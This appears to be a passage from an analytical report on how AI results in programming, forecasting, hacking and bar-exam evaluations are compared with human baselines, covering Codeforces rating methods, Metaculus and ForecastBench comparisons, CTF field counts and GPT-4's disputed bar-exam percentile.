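Averaging is essential because, for most models, the ratings from single contests had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. The models solved so few problems that one more could move them far up the standings. If the contests are independent, averaging 54 of them divides the standard deviation by the square root of 54, or about 7.3, and Quan and colleagues report a final uncertainty of around 50 points. A gap of 300 points between two models is therefore unlikely to be chance, but a gap of 30 could be.

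According to Quan and colleagues, Codeforces updates a contestant's rating by moving it halfway towards their latest performance. The most recent contest therefore always makes up half of the rating, however many the person has entered. If performance in a single contest has a standard deviation of 400, a rating updated this way settles at a standard deviation of about 230, compared with 54 for the average. Quan and colleagues calculate that it would stay at 400, which overstates the problem. Averaging makes sense for a model that nobody is changing, but people improve, so it makes sense to give their recent contests more weight.

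The best of the 33 models was OpenAI's o1-mini, with a rating of 1578, higher than about 89% of human participants. The results are nearly two years old and are of little use for judging current systems, but they show a weakness of the method. Here are o1-mini's average ratings in each kind of contest, with the share of people rated lower, according to the table Quan and colleagues compiled from Codeforces in November 2024.

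| Contests | Number | o1-mini's rating | Share of people below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | 8 | 1197 | 58% |
| Division 2 | 33 | 1541 | 87% |
| Division 3 | 10 | 1906 | 96% |
| Division 4 | 3 | 1792 | 95% |

If the rating adjusted perfectly for the field and the tasks, these four numbers would be about the same, but they differ by up to 709 points, far more than chance would explain. Quan and colleagues observe that models tend to do best in contests that match their level. An evaluator would have called o1-mini an excellent competitor based on Division 3 contests alone, but only slightly better than average based on the combined rounds alone. The final figure of 1578 is close to the Division 2 result largely because 33 of the 54 contests were in Division 2.

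Converting a rating back into a percentile makes the result depend again on which contestants are counted. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 put it ahead of 72% of recent users when DeepMind tested it, but the same rating is ahead of only about 61% of the people in the November 2024 table. The users may have changed between the two dates, and the definition of a participant may also have differed. The rating has the advantage of staying the same in both comparisons, but few readers know what 1238 means without a percentile.

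### Two later versions

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the same equation to rate two earlier Nvidia models on 51 Codeforces rounds from January to July 2025, this time including Division 1. They also changed how they counted failed attempts. The models made eight independent attempts at each problem, in no meaningful order, so Wang and colleagues averaged the penalty over every possible order. If k of the N attempts are correct, an average of (N − k)/(k + 1) failures come before the first success, because the k successes divide the failures into k + 1 groups of equal average size. Only the failures in the first group are penalized. A model with two correct attempts out of eight therefore has two expected failures before its first success, each of which deducts 50 points in an ordinary round.

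Giving the model eight attempts removes some luck, but it doesn't use earlier attempts to improve later ones, whereas a person whose program fails usually tries to work out why before submitting another.

Wang and colleagues published the result of every round, so readers can see the effect of converting ranks to ratings. Their smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, came first in a Division 4 round with 28,033 entries and got a rating of 1522. In a Division 1 round it came 252nd of 1,030 and got 2482. The Division 1 result was the greater achievement, as the ratings correctly show, though the ranks alone would suggest the opposite.

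But 1522 is too low. If all 28,033 people had been rated 1000, the equation would have given the winner about 2780. In nine Division 3 rounds, the same model placed anywhere from 1st to 852nd, yet its ratings all fell between 1699 and 1733. In one of these rounds the smaller model came 67th and the larger one came 1st, and both got 1699. The equation can't give two different ranks in the same field the same rating, so some further rule must have capped the results. The cap appears to be about 100 points above the highest rating each division is meant for. It stops a win over a huge, weak field from inflating the average, but a model could win every Division 3 round and still get a mediocre rating.

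The smaller model's ratings over the 51 rounds average about 1790, with a standard deviation of almost 400. In three of the Division 1 rounds, it solved nothing, came last and was rated below 1000. The larger model was rated 2631 in one round and 938 in another. Wang and colleagues add that a model sometimes solved a very difficult problem but got stuck on a fairly easy one in the same contest. A single rating doesn't show this unevenness, and an evaluator who tested only one round could have reported a very different rating depending on the round.

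Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, report much higher ratings from much less evidence. Solvita is a system in which four AI agents plan, write, test and attack a solution. It attempted 12 Codeforces rounds, each in one sitting and within the official time limit, so its conditions were closer to the human contestants' than those in CodeElo. Li, Tian and colleagues placed it in the old standings and followed CodeElo's method to rate it. With each of three underlying models, it was rated at least 3000, in the site's highest band. The same models without the agents were rated between 2700 and 2850.

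If single-contest ratings vary as much as in CodeElo, an average over 12 contests has an uncertainty of roughly 90 to 140 points. The agents' advantage is probably real, since it appeared with all three models on the same rounds, but their exact level is less certain. Li, Tian and colleagues also say that the rounds took place after the models' training data ended, which is doubtful. They used rounds 952 to 963, and the rounds that Wang and colleagues used from the beginning of 2025 were already numbered around 996. The Solvita rounds must therefore date from 2024 or earlier, and one of the three models was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026. The models could have seen published solutions, and if they did, even a precise conversion to the human scale would give the wrong rating.

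### ALE-Agent's win and its rating

In the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, one result can look very different from a rating. *ALE-Bench* (2025) describes the contest's tasks as hard optimisation problems, such as routing and scheduling, for which nobody knows the best possible solution. The site ranks contestants by the quality of the solutions their programs produce, so they can keep improving until time runs out.

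The Japanese company Sakana AI entered its system, ALE-Agent, in the 58th of these contests on 14 December 2025. The four-hour contest required a production plan involving machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. ALE-Agent took first place with its first submission, two hours in. It lost the lead to a contestant named yosupo, regained it about half an hour later, and won, finishing ahead of 804 human participants. It used about $1,300 of computing, including 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google.

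The press exaggerated this. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, wrote that the system had outperformed 804 professional programmers. Sakana AI more modestly describes the contests as having around 1,000 programmers, some of them experts from industry. The headline was even less accurate, since most of the world's programmers had not entered.

In its announcement of the win, Sakana AI gave ALE-Agent an estimated rating of 2592, which would rank it 66th among AtCoder's active users. The company also acknowledged that AI does not always match the best people. ALE-Agent had entered these contests repeatedly and often done well, but it had never won before. In May 2025, for example, it came 21st of more than 1,000 contestants, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

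ALE-Agent could place 1st in the contest and 66th in the rating because the rating draws on all of its contests, including those in which it did worse, and compares it with every active user, not just those who entered that Sunday's four-hour contest. Someone who is 66th overall can win a contest when the problem suits them and some of the stronger people are absent or have a bad day. The problem did seem to suit ALE-Agent. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, said that the system had tended to do particularly well in short contests. Others in the series last up to two weeks.

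For most purposes, 66th is the better summary. A company that judged ALE-Agent by the win alone would be too optimistic about how it would do on the next optimisation problem. But one clear win is enough to show that an AI system can beat a strong field at this kind of work, and averaging it with 21st places would obscure that.

The rating also has a weakness, because ALE-Agent changed during the period it covers. Sakana AI describes new features in the version that won, and the models that version used in December were not yet available in May. A person's rating also combines old and new results, but few people change as much in seven months as an AI system whose developers have replaced its main components. The rating of 2592 may therefore be too low for the version that won, and may not match the performance of any single version.

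One way round this is to test a single version on many old contests. Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* page describes a benchmark that does this with 40 past contests from the same series. A system submits solutions over a fixed period and receives feedback, and an Elo-like method converts the place it would have taken among the human contestants into a performance figure. Epoch AI then reports the average. This produces many results for a fixed system quickly, but the model may have been trained on the old tasks. Sakana AI would have had to keep entering the same version for months to get both new tasks and an unchanged system, while newer models that could have improved it were already available.

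## The view that the human comparison group should be recruited

A rating accounts for the strength of the people who entered a contest, but it gives no information about people who didn't enter. An evaluator may want to compare an AI system with working professionals, novices or the public. Supporters of recruited panels argue that the evaluator should then choose those people, record their qualifications and control the conditions they work under, because a competition includes only people who decided to take part.

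Whether AI outperforms people can depend on which people it is compared with. On ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of future events, the median member of the public once ranked second, behind only the superforecasters, who have the best records in earlier forecasting. According to Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the public median had dropped to 22nd by October 2025, while the superforecasters still led. Forecasters can differ greatly in skill. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

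### What the STREAM standard requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how AI developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They think much of the standard would also suit tests of hacking. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer with a poor human baseline can still meet it by describing the baseline fully.

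At a minimum, the developer must state how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, how long they had, and what resources they could use. If it calls them "experts", it must also give their field and their education or experience. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited and motivated them, how uncertain the scores are, how long people typically spent on a question, and how their test differed from the AI system's.

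McCaslin and colleagues point out that a badly run human test can make an AI system look more dangerous than it is. People who lack time, tools or a reason to try will score below their ability, and the system will then seem to have surpassed them.

A typical competition can supply some of this information:

| STREAM item | What a typical competition supplies |
|---|---|
| Number of people | A count, though registered and active numbers can differ greatly |
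| Qualifications | Seldom more than a rating or a place won in a qualifying round |
| Recruitment | The entry rule, but not why people entered |
| Scores and their uncertainty | Often every score, so anyone can calculate the spread |
| Time | The time allowed, but seldom the time people spent working |
| Resources | The rules on tools, but seldom what people used |
| Motivation | The prizes, but not how hard anyone tried |
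| Differences from the AI test | Only what the evaluator documents |

Cyber Apocalypse would probably not meet even the minimum requirement on qualifications, since a count of its players doesn't show how many of them worked in security. Olympiads do better because their entry rules show a good deal about the contestants.

The strongest apparent advantage of competitions is statistical, because thousands of scores let an evaluator calculate an average very precisely. But the usual margin of error treats the entrants as a sample from some larger group, and it is hard to say what that group would be, other than people who enter such contests.

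### Metaculus's Pros and bots

Forecasting is a good test of the case for recruitment because Metaculus runs open tournaments and, since 2024, has also compared AI forecasting systems, or bots, with teams of what it calls Pro Forecasters, or Pros. It selects Pros for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the results of the Spring 2026 round in September. Between January and April, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions, which Metaculus had picked largely at random.

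The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid everything they wrote from the bots, which submitted their forecasts in the last hour and a half. If the bots had seen the Pros' forecasts, they could have scored well by copying them.

Metaculus then combined the forecasts on each side, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. It chose the bot team's ten members by their results on questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot chosen because of lucky forecasts was no more likely than any other to be lucky on the 99 questions used in the comparison. Palisade's 90% figure, which came from the best of four agents, had no such safeguard.

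To compare the teams, Metaculus takes the probability that each gave to the outcome that happened and calculates a head-to-head score:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 70%, and it happens, the bots score about −15. The score for a round is the average over its questions.

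| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means roughly that when the Pros gave a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots gave it 57%. At −1.25, the bots would have given it 69%. The Pros were still ahead in Spring 2026, but the interval includes zero, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

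The gap stayed small in the next round, which included 274 bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros led by 0.26 points. If the teams had been equally good, a lead at least that large for either side would have occurred about 94% of the time.

Two Spring results suggest that the Pros kept more of an edge than the average implies. The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, and the average was close only because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, and the questions were independent, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Nine of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot, whereas only four did in the Summer round.

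The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team in Spring, so combining bots helped the bots considerably. Combining the Pros probably helped less, because they had already read one another's forecasts. Comparing one bot with one Pro, to see whether the bot can replace the Pro, would therefore give a different answer from comparing groups of ten.

Chance has a large effect with only 99 questions, because a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. If the bots give 2% to an event that happens and the Pros give it 20%, the bots score −230 on that question and their average falls by 2.3 points, nearly twice the Spring gap of 1.25. If the gap stayed the same and the scores remained as variable, Metaculus would need about 830 questions for the interval to exclude zero. The interval would still account only for the choice of questions, though ten other Pros might have done better or worse.

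### The Metaculus Cup

On September 5, three days after Metaculus published the Spring results, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of human and bot entrants, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, AI systems came first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat bots from four startups that together had raised more than $15 million.

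The two announcements covered different months, so they need not conflict. The Spring round used questions from January to April, whereas the Cup that ended in September was the summer one. Metaculus runs its bot tournaments on the same calendar as the Cup, so the Summer round is the better match for that Cup. In that round, the Pros and the bot team were nearly level. Bots as good as the Pros should finish near the top of an open field, unless many of the entrants are also as good as the Pros.

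The Cup's scoring also differs slightly from the comparison with the Pros. Cup entrants earn the most points by being closest to the truth for the longest time, while the comparison counts only the forecasts that stand when a question closes. A bot can update every forecast every day, which few people would do for a share of $5,000. Telling the Future, written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. It nevertheless calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The forecaster has an interest in AI doing well, so his caution carries some weight.

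Many of the Cup's entrants also skip most of the questions. In the Spring 2026 Cup, a bot that Metaculus ran came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it ahead of only 39% of that group.

The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* calls the Cup "a competition among prediction champions", which would be a fair description of the Pros. Hindustan Times more carefully notes that the people who enter Metaculus's competitions are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

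### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench uses a chosen comparison group, but its human results are old. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the startup Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute warned that the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

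Half of the benchmark's questions come from regular data such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Institute considers these the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these market questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculates the market scores from the published data and describes the human forecasts in more detail. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024, and 57 of the market questions they answered have since been settled. AI systems have answered as many as 3,076 market questions, none of which the superforecasters answered.

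To compare people and AI on different questions, the Institute measures how much each improved on the market. It takes a forecast's squared error, which ranges from 0 if the forecaster was certain and right to 1 if certain and wrong, and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the same question. The superforecasters' average error was 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on the questions it forecast. The 95% intervals, 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters and 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi, largely overlap.

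This method could be unfair if one side had questions on which it was easier to beat the market. Dominus found that forecasters tend to gain more on questions about which the market is uncertain. But correcting for the mix of questions would raise the superforecasters' margin only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so the difference in questions seems to matter less than the small number of human results.

The published scores can still mislead, because the Institute converts the errors to a different scale. On this scale, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect foresight. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traces the fall to harder questions entering the pool, which changed the conversion. Anyone who compared an AI system's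 August score with the human score from April would have underestimated the system.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in them staying ahead of AI. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their normal method. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems rely on market prices, since one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The superforecasters saw market prices too, as Dominus points out, and at least one of them wrote that the current price seemed about right.

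The complaint about working conditions is fair, and McCaslin and colleagues have the same concern about human tests. But Metaculus's Pros did discuss their forecasts, on current questions, and by Summer 2026 they no longer had a clear lead. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's comparisons as ones in which the Pros led "by a large margin", but the Spring results made that out of date less than six weeks later.

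Here are the three comparisons together.

| Comparison | People | How they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Pros, Spring 2026 | Ten, chosen for their record | As a team, on the same 99 questions as the bots | Pros ahead by 1.25 points (0.26 in Summer), neither significant |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Whoever entered | Individually, on as many questions as they liked | AI first, second and fifth |
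| ForecastBench, July 2026 | 39 superforecasters | Once, in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems | No significant difference |

All three results are what we would expect if the best AI systems were now about as good as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but none shows that AI is clearly better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites ForecastBench and the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance". The results from the two human groups chosen for skill support "equal", but "beat" depends mainly on the Cup, whose human entrants were not chosen that way.

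### Ten professionals in a hacking test

Recruited panels in cybersecurity are usually much weaker statistically. The ten professionals whom Lin and colleagues paid to test a university network would satisfy many of STREAM's items, and more than an open CTF would.

With ten people, though, each person accounts for ten percentage points. If an AI system beat nine of them, the 95% interval for the share of similar professionals it would beat would run from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the system could be exceptional or only slightly better than average. All ten professionals found a critical vulnerability, but even if only 74% of such professionals could do so, ten chosen at random would all succeed about 5% of the time.

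Even these figures hold only if the ten are a random sample of professionals. People who accept an invitation select themselves too, and they may have more free time or more interest in AI than those who decline. An evaluator who records invitations can at least report how many people declined.

### The cost of recruiting, and the reply

Larger panels quickly become expensive. To illustrate good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues describe an invented panel of 15 biologists who average 62% on a test, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Each earns $200 an hour for up to eight hours, so the fees could reach $24,000 before bonuses. An evaluator who wanted an interval half as wide would need about 60 biologists, whose fees could reach $96,000, and might not find that many with the right experience.

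Elite forecasters cost even more. Hindustan Times reports that a single forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. At that price, the 830 questions needed to tell whether a gap the size of Metaculus's in Spring is real would cost over $8 million, though Metaculus may well pay its Pros much less than a commercial client would. The expense is also why evaluators are tempted to reuse old human results while the AI systems improve. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, more than two years after the last.

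Pay doesn't guarantee effort either. Lin and colleagues paid a flat fee, so their professionals earned the same however much they found. An evaluator can add bonuses for good results, as McCaslin and colleagues do in their example, but would struggle to match the prestige of winning a major contest. The best people may not be for hire. A team ranked third in the world took part in one of the contests that GPT-5 entered in 2025, without an evaluator having to recruit the team.

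Supporters of competitions reply that competitions solve these problems and also renew the human results every season. They are largely right about the number of entrants, the inclusion of elite performers and the freshness of the results, but less convincing about effort. In the Spring 2026 Cup, fewer than one in twenty entrants forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, whereas each of Metaculus's ten Pros answered at least 96 of their 99 questions.

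The two approaches also depend on each other. Metaculus could choose good Pros only because they already had track records on its site, many of them from tournaments. Other evaluators could likewise invite people who did well in a competition over several seasons to take a later test under controlled conditions. They should not use the results that they selected people on as the baseline, since some of those people will have been lucky, as some of the bots were.

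Large competitions work for finding the best people, but not typical ones. An employer deciding whether to use AI for routine analysis needs to compare it with ordinary analysts, most of whom never enter a forecasting tournament. Contest results are even less informative about novices, since those who enter often solve nothing.

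## Who is counted in the field

Counting novices who solve nothing improves the percentile of everyone above them. An evaluator has to decide whether to include these novices, and the decision can double or halve the reported figure.

### Registered and active teams

CAI was the best AI agent at both of Palisade's contests. In the first, AI vs. Humans, it came 20th, which put it in the top 5.0% of the 403 registered teams but only the top 12.7% of the 158 active teams (those that solved at least one challenge). Petrov and Volkov give both figures for each event, but use the more flattering one in their abstract. Which teams are counted matters even more for the weaker agents at Cyber Apocalypse.

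| Agent and place | Share of registered teams | Share of active teams |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, 20th in AI vs. Humans | Top 5.0% of 403 | Top 12.7% of 158 |
| CAI, 859th at Cyber Apocalypse | Top 10.6% of 8,129 | Top 21.5% of 3,994 |
| Claude Code, 2,496th | Top 30.7% | Top 62.5% |
| Aider, 2,953rd | Top 36.3% | Top 73.9% |
| React&Plan, 3,199th | Top 39.4% | Top 80.1% |

React&Plan solved 2 of the 62 challenges. Palisade could accurately have said that it beat 4,930 teams, or 61% of those registered, but 4,135 of those teams had solved nothing. Teams that solved nothing made up more than half of those registered, so any agent that solved a single challenge would have beaten the median team.

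The claim that the best agent "outperforms 90% humans" also depends on counting each team as one human. Registered teams averaged 2.3 players, and the stronger teams were probably larger. If the 858 teams ahead of CAI had five players each, they would have included 23% of registered players. CAI, which beat 89% of the teams, would then have beaten teams containing 77% of the players.

All the counts in the table come from Petrov and Volkov's paper, and other accounts of AI vs. Humans differ. Hack The Box describes all 403 teams as human and counts about 150 active teams, whereas Petrov and Volkov count 158, of which 152 were human and 6 were AI. Anthropic ranked Claude among 161 teams. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues place CAI 21st of 163, and also list it as 6th after three hours and 1st among the AI teams. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) repeat Hack The Box's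 figures but date the March event to April, when Hack The Box published its account.

These disagreements hardly affect the result. CAI finished between the top 12% and the top 14% under every count of active teams. Counting registered teams instead makes a much larger difference.

### Sampling biases and their direction

Whether a bias makes AI look better than it is depends on whom an evaluator wants to compare it with. For example, an evaluator might want to compare an AI system with working security professionals but have only the standings of an open contest.

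Counting teams that signed up but never attempted a challenge makes AI look better. Removing every team without a solve overcorrects, because some of those teams tried and failed. At the NeuroGrid contest, Hack The Box counted 1,337 registered human teams, of which 958 attempted a challenge and 441 solved at least one. Of the 896 teams that solved nothing, 379 never tried and 517 tried without success. Those 517 belong in a comparison with people who made an attempt. If the same share of registered teams attempted a challenge at Cyber Apocalypse, about 5,800 teams did, and CAI was in the top 15% of them.

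Some entrants try only a few tasks, which also flatters an AI system that attempts them all. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, describe a ten-day data-science contest with 17 challenges from six industries. It drew more than 400 registrations, but only 29 teams, with 80 members in total, made a valid submission. Luo and colleagues placed several AI systems among those 29, so idle sign-ups did not affect the ranking. Skipped challenges did. A team that ranked r among the n teams submitting to a challenge scored

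(n + 1 − r) / n

The winner got 1, the team in last place got 1/n, and a team that skipped the challenge got 0. The organisers averaged these scores within each industry and then across the six industries.

If every team had entered every challenge, the average score would have been just over 0.5. The median team scored 0.156, less than a team would have got by winning every challenge in one industry and skipping the other five. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model that Luo and colleagues included for comparison, did no better than the median in any single industry, but its overall score of 0.183 was above the median and placed it 14th. The best AI system came 9th, and Luo and colleagues conclude that AI working alone falls short of the top quarter of teams. Skipped challenges helped the AI systems, so they don't undermine that conclusion.

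Counting casual entrants and beginners also makes AI look better. PicoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab runs, had 14,286 participants in 2026, including 4,338 middle and high school students. According to Kearns and colleagues, most participants each year are competing for the first time. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, only 20% to 26% of active first-timers solved at least one hard challenge, while teams ranked 6th to 50th solved between 71% and 88% of the hard challenges. An AI system that solved half of them would compare very well with the first-timers but poorly with those teams.

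People who quit early also lower the human scores. This matters most in long online contests, which many people treat as a hobby around work or study. Even the top 50 teams at PicoCTF in 2021 made 88% of their solves in the first half of a two-week event. An agent that keeps working until the end gains on people who have stopped. The evaluator can't tell from the standings whether those people stopped because they couldn't solve any more problems or because they had no more free time.

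Strong players may skip easy events, which makes AI look better at those events. The community site CTFtime ranks teams across contests and gives each contest a weight from 0 to 100, meant to reflect its difficulty. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the EU's cybersecurity agency, analysed 879 contests listed there and found that the weights clustered around 25. DEF CON, HITCON and PlaidCTF had weights above 90. The best teams gain little in the rankings from an ordinary contest, so presumably they enter fewer of them. Beating 95% of the field at such a contest may therefore mean beating very few elite teams. On Codeforces the bias may be reversed, because stronger programmers seem to enter more often than weaker ones, as AlphaCode's developers suggested.

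It is less clear which way self-selection into contests as a whole biases the baseline. People who practise CTF challenges for fun may be better at them than professionals who spend their days on other security work, which would make AI look worse than it should. But of the 22 prominent contests that Janse van Rensburg and Baker studied in detail, only four targeted skilled professionals, and most were for students or the general public. So a field can include both hobbyists who are better than the typical professional and students who are much worse.

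Comparing an AI system with teams makes it look weaker than comparing it with individuals, and a system that ties with a large team may well be better than any single member of that team. If five people each have a 30% chance of solving a challenge, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will solve it 83% of the time. Teammates tend to get stuck on the same things, so the real gain is smaller. Many of the top teams in AI vs. Humans had five members, though a team of two came second. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found that several major contests set no limit on team size.

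Repeat entrants can make the field stronger or weaker, depending on why they return. People who come back to a contest because they enjoy it tend to improve. Among 800 PicoCTF participants who competed again before AI tools were widely available, 84% raised their percentile, according to Kearns and colleagues. AI looks worse against a field of such people than against newcomers. People who retake an exam because they failed it make the field weaker. An evaluator who pools several contests also counts frequent entrants several times, so ten contests with 1,000 entrants each may involve far fewer than 10,000 people.

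Entry rules on age, language and region also affect the human baseline. Age was the most common restriction among the 22 contests, and a field of teenagers will usually make AI look better than a field of adults would. Publicly funded contests often limited entry by location, which can exclude strong foreign teams as well as weak ones. One contest tested applicants' English. Even without such a test, challenges written in English handicap some contestants more than they handicap a language model. Almost all contests on CTFtime were open to anyone, but many people would have had to compete in a second language.

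Most of these biases make AI look better than it is when the contest is large, easy and open. Evaluators who don't know the size of each bias can't subtract it from the headline figure, but they can check whether a finding changes when they use a different comparison group.

### NeuroGrid's comparison bands

Hack The Box compared the solve rates of NeuroGrid's human-supervised AI teams and human-only teams, first among all teams that had tried a challenge and then in progressively narrower percentage bands. The team counts below assume that it applied each percentage separately to the AI teams and the human teams.

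| Band | Approximate number of teams | AI solve rate relative to human |
|---|---|---|
| All that attempted a challenge | 120 AI, 958 human | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 30 AI, 240 human | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 12 AI, 96 human | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 6 AI, 48 human | 1.69 times |

Even so, only a human team solved every challenge. The contest can therefore be fairly described as showing either that AI triples a team's output or that the best hackers are still human. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose agent won the $50,000 top prize, call contests of this type "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". That description fits the ratio for the whole field much better than the top of the standings.

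Much of the AI teams' advantage across the field came from a larger share of them solving at least one challenge. More than half of the human teams that tried a challenge never solved one, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the average solve rate was 27% for AI and 16% for humans, a ratio of about 1.7. Including the teams that tried but solved none lowers the rates to about 20% and 7% and raises the ratio to about 2.7. Including the teams that never tried as well raises the ratio to about 2.9.

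Some of this difference may have nothing to do with AI. A team that connects an agent to the contest has already shown some commitment, whereas a human team can register in a few minutes and lose interest. If the people on the AI teams were more determined, the ratio for the whole field overstates what the AI contributed.

Hack The Box's 3.2 is higher than 2.7 because it divides the AI solve rate by the human solve rate for each challenge and then averages those ratios. Suppose AI teams solve an easy challenge 60% of the time and people solve it 30% of the time, while the rates for a hard challenge are 4% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 4, so the average is 3, even though the AI teams' overall rate is only about twice as high. This method stops popular challenges from dominating the result, but a few solves on a hard challenge can change it considerably.

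Hack The Box has also described the groups inconsistently. In its briefing, the 27% and 16% are for teams that completed at least one challenge, but its press release attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams", which makes the AI result sound much more impressive.

The speed comparison also depends on the performance band. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster than human teams across all teams that solved a challenge, and about four times as fast in the top 5%. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams. These reports could both be true, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* contradicts the 43% figure, reporting that AI teams were slightly slower across all solving teams. The figure for the top teams is less disputed, but it may be based on only six AI teams. Solve times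 also exist only for teams that finished a challenge.

Some evaluators include only the top human finishers from the start. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* compares 12 autonomous agent entries with the ten best human teams in a contest. The best agent entry took second place, and the next two would have come third and fifth. This comparison is demanding for the strongest agents but much less useful for the weakest, one of which scored only 300 points, because an entry that finishes below tenth place could rank anywhere in the rest of the field.

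The band matters less for some measures. Petrov and Volkov recalculated their 50% time horizon for Cyber Apocalypse, counting different shares of the top human teams as experts, and the estimates stayed at a similar order of magnitude. In their text, they attribute the headline figure of one hour to the median participant, but they label the chart as showing the top 1% of human teams.

### GPT-4's bar-exam percentile

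The best-known dispute over a comparison group concerned GPT-4's result on a bar exam. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, with 298 points out of 400, a score in the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the examiners don't publish official percentiles.

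Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile ranking matched charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most February test-takers have already failed the exam in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. The median Uniform Bar Exam score was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July. Martínez then compared the same GPT-4 score with those of other groups.

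| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Even the July group included repeat takers, who made up about 23% of the national total. To estimate the results for first-timers, Martínez assumed that their scores followed a bell curve. He took its average from official data and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. On this curve, 62% of first-timers scored below GPT-4 and 31% scored below 270, the most common pass mark. The other 69% passed, and 31 of every 69 of them scored below GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile among first-timers who passed. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but this arithmetic supports the 45th, the figure in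 his results.

GPT-4's bar exam score ranked in the top tenth or slightly below the middle, depending on which test-takers it was compared with. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a legal education course that first-timers were the fairest comparison in general, and people who had passed were the fairest for a claim about lawyers. Many readers took OpenAI's top-tenth figure as a claim about lawyers, but it was based on a group dominated by people who had failed the exam, a particularly poor choice for that claim.

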